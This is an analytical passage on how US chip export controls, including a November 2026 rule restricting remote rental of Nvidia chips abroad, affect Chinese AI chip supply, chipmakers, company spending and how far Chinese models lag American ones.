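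Free software is making it easier to leave Nvidia's CUDA. Many companies run AI models through programs such as vLLM and SGLang, which communicate with the chip. Both officially support Moore Threads' chips, according to 杨, so a company that uses either program may have to rewrite little of its own code to leave Nvidia. JD.com's cloud business plans a cluster of 100,000 Moore Threads chips, even though Washington had cleared JD.com to buy Nvidia's H200s.

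Switching from one Chinese chipmaker to another can still be difficult. Analysts cited by Zhang point to the cost of adapting models and other software. Huawei, Cambricon and Moore Threads each have their own software, so the bans have divided the developers who leave CUDA among several smaller platforms, and none gets all the users, bug reports and tools that CUDA would lose.

### Studies of earlier restrictions

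Economists have measured what happened to Chinese companies after other American export controls. Their results differ partly because some studied only companies that lost suppliers, while others also studied companies whose foreign competitors lost customers.

*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines a 2007 American rule on goods that China's military might use. The draft rule covered 77 product categories, but officials dropped 18 before it took effect. The paper compares Chinese companies that had imported the restricted goods with companies that had imported only the dropped ones, before and after 2007. The first group's imports of the restricted goods from all countries fell by 55%. Relative to the second group, the first group's research spending rose by 49% and its patent applications by 41%.

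Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods reacted even more strongly. Their patent applications for related technology rose by 361%, though probably from a low base, since the chance that a supplier would file any such patent rose by only 4.4 percentage points. Huawei and Cambricon resemble these suppliers, while Alibaba and Baidu, which now also design chips, resemble the importers. This is the best statistical support for Huang's argument, but a patent doesn't guarantee a working chip. Officials had also dropped the 18 categories partly because they mattered less to the military or were available elsewhere, so the two groups of companies may have differed in other ways. Matching companies more closely gave similar results, however.

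Studies of the Entity List, the blacklist to which the US added Huawei in 2019, give less support to Huang's claim. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) compared blacklisted Chinese companies with similar unlisted ones. Blacklisting reduced patent applications by 9.9%, or by 14% after an adjustment for quality. The entire decline came from companies that had previously worked with American inventors. Companies with the most patents suffered less, and those in fields that supplied technology to the blacklisted fields filed slightly more patents.

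Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, found that patents and research spending both rose after blacklisting. They studied only companies listed on mainland Chinese stock exchanges between 2017 and 2022, which excludes Huawei. *The Impact of the Trade War* (2024) found that sanctions had no significant effect on Chinese innovation, but that American tariffs on Chinese exports weakened companies' incentive to innovate by reducing demand for their products. The same logic suggests that a chip ban should strengthen that incentive by increasing demand for Chinese products.

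Blacklisting has a clearer effect on sales. In *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) followed 149 blacklisted companies and found that their revenue fell by 58% and their employment by 33% relative to similar companies. Revenue was down 35% after one year and 82% after five, and it fell fastest in electronics and computing. The damage may be greater, because the study left out companies that stopped publishing accounts soon after blacklisting. But the average company in the study had only about 640 employees, so the results are weak evidence about a giant like Huawei, whose revenue was almost back to its peak by 2025. Cambricon's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times its revenue in all of 2022, the year BIS blacklisted it.

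These results broadly fit the model. Companies tend to shrink when they lose American parts and machines, as Huawei did after losing TSMC, but they tend to innovate more when their customers can no longer buy American products. Chinese AI chipmakers are in both situations, and none of the studies measures their combined effect.

American companies lose sales whether or not the bans sped up Chinese chipmakers. *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a 2024 study by Crosignani, Han and colleagues for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that an American supplier's shares fell by 2.5% on average when BIS blacklisted one of its Chinese customers. The suppliers lost $130 billion in market value in total, or $857 million each on average. Their revenue fell by 8.6%, according to Today in the Markets, and they didn't find replacement customers within three years. Nvidia did find replacements,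 because demand for its chips boomed outside China. The blacklisted companies found new Chinese suppliers and bought more from other countries.

*Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) uses an economic model to estimate who would gain if the United States stopped selling any semiconductors to China. American companies would lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year, but Chinese companies would gain only $9 billion. South Korean companies would gain more than twice as much, and European, Taiwanese and Japanese companies would also each gain more than Chinese ones. But no company in those places sells a close substitute for Nvidia's AI accelerators, so Chinese chipmakers would probably win a larger share of that business, up to the limit of what they can make.

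## Whether China has all the chips it needs

Chinese AI companies want far more chips than they can get, judging by their orders, the chips they rent abroad and what they tell investors. It is much harder to know whether the Chinese state has enough for its own security needs. Huang may have meant only those needs when he told Fox Business that China "obviously has all the chips they need".

### Enough for the state

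The Chinese government doesn't publish how many AI chips its armed forces and security services use or want, and there is no well-known outside estimate. But a rough calculation suggests that Huang's claim is plausible if he meant only the state. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of Nvidia's H800s, which have the same computing power as the H200. On paper, about 4,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s would match them:

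- DeepSeek's cluster: 2,000 × 15,824 ≈ 31.6 million TPP
- Ascend 950s with the same total: 31.6 million ÷ 8,000 ≈ 4,000

This would be less than 1% of the 572,000 chips Huawei shipped in China in the first half of 2026. The armed forces might need more, because training on Ascend is harder than the specifications suggest and they would also need chips to run their models. But even if they needed ten times as many, the government could reserve 40,000 chips and leave companies with more than 90% of Huawei's supply. Surveillance could be an exception, because analysing video from cameras across the country takes a lot of computing.

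Beijing's behaviour also fits the narrower claim. In November 2025 it reportedly told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, which would have been an odd decision if it feared running short of chips for its own use. But it may have knowingly accepted worse chips in return for security.

Even if the state has enough chips, that doesn't refute the case for the restrictions. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, the US government has been trying since 2022 to limit the computing power Chinese companies can use for the most advanced AI, both military and civilian. How many chips China's armed forces need also depends on what their opponents have. A few thousand might be enough for the systems China uses today but far too few to match an American military that uses models trained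 on hundreds of thousands.

### Orders for a workstation card

Evidence about companies is much better. Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* reported in October 2026 that the three companies had ordered more than three million of Nvidia's new RTX Pro 5500 cards at about $11,400 each. Huang had valued the entire Chinese market for 2026 at $50 billion.

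The RTX Pro 5500 is for workstations, the powerful desktop computers that engineers and film editors use. It has 84 gigabytes of memory and the same number of CUDA cores (small arithmetic units) as Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Milliárdos Nvidia-rendelés Kínából* (2026). A 70-gigabyte model would therefore fit on one card. The memory is GDDR7, which is made for graphics cards and is slower than the HBM in an H200.

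Nvidia may legally sell the RTX PRO 5500, a workstation card, in China. American export rules set lower limits on computing power and density for chips designed or marketed for data centres, so a workstation card can be more powerful before it needs a licence. *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Chinese companies ordering it nevertheless plan to use it mainly for AI inference.

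Approval in Washington doesn't guarantee that Beijing will let the cards in. In September 2025, Beijing told large companies to stop buying a similar card, the RTX Pro 6000D. Stan reports that the card also sold poorly because Chinese companies were hoping Washington would soon allow something better. They have since largely given up that hope, and computing power is still scarce. Companies with enough Chinese chips would have little reason to settle for a weaker Nvidia card now.

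The reported orders have kept growing, though the reports do not all measure the same thing. Two of the values in the table are the number of cards multiplied by $11,400.

| Report | Cards | Value | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters, 20 October | over 3 million | over $35 billion | Orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent |
| Reuters, 20 October | over 6 million | over $68 billion (calculated) | Orders from all customers in China |
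| Castellano, citing Reuters of 23 November | over 6 million | nearly $70 billion | Interest in buying, without firm orders |
| The Information, 2 December | over 10 million | over $114 billion (calculated) | Orders in China |

The last row comes from *中, 美 규제 피해 엔비디아 PC용 GPU 대량 확보* (정, 2026), a Korean article that cites the American technology publication The Information. The article also reports that ByteDance and other Chinese companies have linked large numbers of the cards in early tests and found that they can do the first and longest stage of training for small models. This uses more electricity than training on data-centre chips.

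Nvidia can't turn most of these orders into revenue, because it can't make enough cards. One of Reuters' sources said the company could produce at most three million worldwide in 2027, and another said it had told partners to expect 5% to 10% of what they had requested. For the three largest buyers, that would mean:

- At 5%: 150,000 cards, or about $1.7 billion
- At 10%: 300,000 cards, or about $3.4 billion

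Buyers expected only tens of thousands of cards by early 2027, about 1% of the total ordered, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026). 정 reports that Nvidia intends to make six million over the next one to two years, which would bring in about $66 billion if it sold them all. But some would go to customers outside China, and Nvidia's next data-centre chips will compete with the card for capacity at TSMC.

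The orders probably also exaggerate demand. A company that expects to receive a tenth of what it asks for has reason to ask for ten times what it wants. If all three did this, their real demand would be closer to 300,000 cards than three million. The jump from six million to ten million in six weeks doesn't show that demand rose by two-thirds, because buyers may have been trying to improve their place in the queue.

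Completed purchases are more reliable evidence, and Chinese companies had already bought more than a million gaming and workstation cards in a year. Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, reported that China had doubled its AI chip production in 2026 but still could not meet demand from its largest technology companies. Rui Ma, founder of the research firm Tech Buzz China, had also said in June that demand exceeded supply, according to ABC News. In the same article, He Hui of the research firm Omdia said that China "now believes in its own self-sufficiency and supply capabilities". Both could be right, since Chinese officials may expect their factories to catch up while companies are still short of chips.

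Part of the shortage is Beijing's own choice, since it has so far let in only small numbers of the H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. Beijing must therefore consider the shortage bearable, at least compared with depending on Nvidia again. This gives Huang's remark some support if "need" means what the Chinese government is prepared to manage with, but none if it means what the companies would buy.

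### Renting Nvidia chips abroad

Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips that never enter China. A developer in Beijing can rent B300s in a Malaysian data centre, send its data and software there over the internet, and download the trained model. Renting gives the developer access to chips that the US government bans from sale to China and avoids the Chinese government's limits on imports.

This was legal for years because BIS's interpretation of "export" left computing power provided over a network outside its rules. BIS took that view in a January 2009 opinion and confirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). From 2023, a Chinese company needed a licence to buy restricted chips for its own data centre in Malaysia, but it could rent the same chips from a Malaysian company without one.

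AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters article, calls renting computing power abroad a "crucial workaround" for Chinese companies that train the most advanced models. Most of the data centres are in Southeast Asia. Market-share figures for China exclude this computing power because the chips are in other countries and usually belong to someone else.

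In November 2026 Chinese companies hurried to reserve more rented Nvidia chip capacity abroad. They feared that the scandal around Huang, which included the Megaspeed inquiry, would prompt Washington to restrict renting, according to The Business Times' *China AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity amid spy scandal* (2026). A large Chinese cloud provider discussed whether to lock in capacity, and other companies contacted data-centre operators directly. Smaller AI labs were considering the same. Companies with enough chips at home would have had much less reason to hurry.

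### The rule of 19 November

Washington restricted renting a week later. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around its limits on shipping chips. The rule took effect on 19 November.

According to Morrison Foerster, anyone who exports or transfers restricted AI chips now needs a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The requirement applies worldwide and also covers companies from Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo. It includes their foreign subsidiaries, because BIS goes by the headquarters of the ultimate parent company. BIS defines "significant" as a total processing performance of more than 12 million, which is not very many modern chips:

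- H200s: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758
- B300s: 12,000,000 ÷ 54,000 ≈ 222

The chips DeepSeek used to train V3 total more than two and a half times this limit, and developers use far more for the largest models today. BIS combines the computing power of data centres linked to work as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a cluster between two connected buildings. A Chinese company might still rent a few hundred chips in each of several unconnected data centres. That could be enough to run finished models for users, but it is a poor way to train a large model because training requires the chips to exchange results constantly.

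Wiley points out that BIS has narrowed its old exemption for cloud computing without abolishing it. The licence requirement applies to moving chips or changing their use, and small rentals remain possible. An operator that bought chips for local customers may also need a licence if it later wants to rent them to a Chinese company. BIS now requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

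Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one risk losing access to future chip exports. Chinese companies may therefore not have lost any rented chips by early December, and most of the evidence about the rule's effects is plans and forecasts.

### What Chinese companies expect to lose

Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, normally releases a major model every six months. It expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its computing power abroad, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot could presumably still train models on chips in China, but more slowly.

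Another Chinese lab, Z.AI, missed its November target for releasing GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights. The new rule had only just taken effect, so it can't have caused the initial delay. One source partly blamed better defences against distillation, which OpenAI and Anthropic have been trying to prevent. The source said the loss of computing power could now delay GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later. On 23 November Z.AI instead released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights, and said a new design let it match models three or four times its size.

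The rental market reacted quickly. The Business Times reports that the price of an hour on a B300 fell 7%, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November, and that data centres in Asia began looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. Prices could have fallen for other reasons, but the drop suggests that Chinese companies had been renting enough chips to affect the market.

The largest companies are changing their budgets. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.4 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027, and is considering moving up to half of its budget for Nvidia chips and related hardware to Chinese suppliers, according to AsiaOne. At the recent price of about 250,000 yuan for Huawei's 950DT, half of the 30 billion would buy 60,000 of them:

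15,000,000,000 ÷ 250,000 = 60,000

That is nearly a fifth of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and DeepSeek wants half. Alibaba, which had planned to spend even more than Tencent on Nvidia chips abroad, is also moving part of its budget to Chinese chips, as is ByteDance. Tencent expects Huawei to remain its largest Chinese supplier but may buy more from Enflame, a chipmaker it partly owns. Alibaba plans to spend more on its own T-Head chips, while ByteDance is developing its own chips and will keep buying from Huawei and Cambricon.

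Within two weeks, a new American restriction has persuaded Nvidia's customers to plan larger orders from its Chinese competitors, which is the effect Huang warned about. But the same rule makes it harder for those competitors to fill the orders, because it removed one way for Chinese chip designers to use advanced foreign factories without an individual licence. AsiaOne reports that TSMC has suspended some of those designers' orders and is steering them towards much older manufacturing processes.

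Three of Reuters' sources expect Chinese cloud companies' total AI investment to slow. If Chinese chips were plentiful, the companies could buy those with the money they would have spent on Nvidia's. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors on 19 November that the company might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said of the new rule, "It sets everyone back in China." Companies can also cut spending for other reasons, such as doubts about whether it will pay off. But Lau had little to gain from exaggerating, because investors dislike bad news and Beijing wants companies to show confidence in Chinese chips.

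### Smuggled chips

Smuggling adds to China's supply, but estimates of how much vary widely. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. If all of them were H100s, 140,000 chips would provide about 16% as much computing power as Epoch AI expects from Huawei's chips in 2026. The figure would be about 1% at the bottom of the range and could be a third or more near the top.

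The estimate is also two years old, and smuggling could have grown or shrunk since. ABC News mentions several recent smuggling cases as a sign of China's appetite for Nvidia's technology. The cases are poor evidence of how much is smuggled in total, since prosecutors learn about only some of the shipments. But buyers would have little reason to take the risk if they could easily get equally good chips legally.

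### How far behind the models are

A severe shortage of chips should eventually lead to worse models. The available estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models mostly compare open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed models, which people can use only through the company that runs them. The best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so the comparison is a reasonable but imperfect guide to the gap between the countries.

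Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open models were behind closed ones. If a closed model reached a benchmark score on 1 March and an open model first matched it on 1 June, the open model would be 92 days behind. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by this method.

*The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, used two other data sources. One was Epoch AI's index of general ability. The other came from METR, an American non-profit that tests how long a task AI models can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. In October, Epoch AI published a separate estimate for cybersecurity.

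| Source | What it measures | How far open models are behind |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General benchmark scores, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General benchmark scores, Amazon's Ergo | 177 days |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Epoch AI's index of general ability | about 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task, from METR's data | about 4.4 months |
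| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

A lag of a few months can still mean a noticeable difference in ability. By Mozilla's estimate, the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. A lag of 4.4 months therefore means that they can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long:

2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

When an open model can complete an eight-hour task, the best closed model can complete one of about 14 hours. But open models have been improving faster, and the length of task they can complete has doubled every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But Chinese labs achieved that pace while they could still rent chips abroad and distil American models more easily.

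The size of the measured gap also depends on the test. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue against comparing models from different years on a single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects the period when it was designed. An old test that every good model passes will make the gap look small, and a new one may measure skills that some developers have not yet tried to teach. They still consider two Chinese models from 2026, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, capable of many of the programming and other tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. The larger gap in cybersecurity suggests that Chinese models are weaker in some areas than a general score implies.

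### Why a small gap can go with a shortage

The gap in months can be small even if Chinese labs have far fewer chips. Suppose the best labs' effective computing power, meaning their chips multiplied by improvements in their methods, grows tenfold every year. A lab that has the same methods but 1/k as many chips will then be behind by:

lag in years = log₁₀(k)

If growth were tenfold a year, China would be a year behind with a tenth of the chips and about three and a half months behind with half. A three-month lag would mean it had about 56% as many chips. The tenfold rate is invented, but whenever the best models improve very quickly, even a large disadvantage in chips amounts to a fairly short delay.

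If a Chinese lab really had only a tenth as many chips and was still just three months behind, something else would have to make up for most of the difference. Distillation is one possible explanation, because learning from a stronger model's answers takes much less computing than discovering how to produce them. Chinese labs can also read published research, and American releases show them which goals are achievable. The Business Times describes their ability to build competitive models much more cheaply as a key advantage, which the rental rule and the defences against distillation now threaten.

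A model that a Chinese lab trains on rented B300s in Malaysia counts as Chinese in every estimate of the gap, but it isn't evidence that China has enough chips at home. The small gap in December 2026 is therefore partly due to Chinese labs' access to American chips abroad, which the new rule is meant to end.

Training a leading model also takes only a small part of a country's chips. A company short of computing power can give its best chips to the team training the next model and make users wait, charge them more, or offer them a smaller model. Such a shortage would barely affect benchmark scores, but it would show up in the demand for chips to run finished models, which is what Chinese companies mainly want the RTX Pro 5500 for.

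Amazon's Ergo shows that talent, methods and priorities can outweigh a large advantage in chips, at least for a single model. Ergo is the best American open model, and Amazon can freely buy Nvidia's newest chips, yet Ergo is almost twice as far behind as Kimi. Amazon may have put less effort into Ergo than Moonshot put into Kimi, which had to be the best model Moonshot could make.

Chinese developers still say that a shortage of computing power holds them back. DeepSeek has repeatedly called this its main constraint, and Moonshot's forecast gives an idea of how losing more computing power would affect them. If Moonshot releases a model that is three months behind the best American ones and replaces it six months later, the old model is about nine months behind by then. With a year between releases, it would be about 15 months behind, even if each new model were as close to the best American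 ones at release as Kimi K3.1 Pro.
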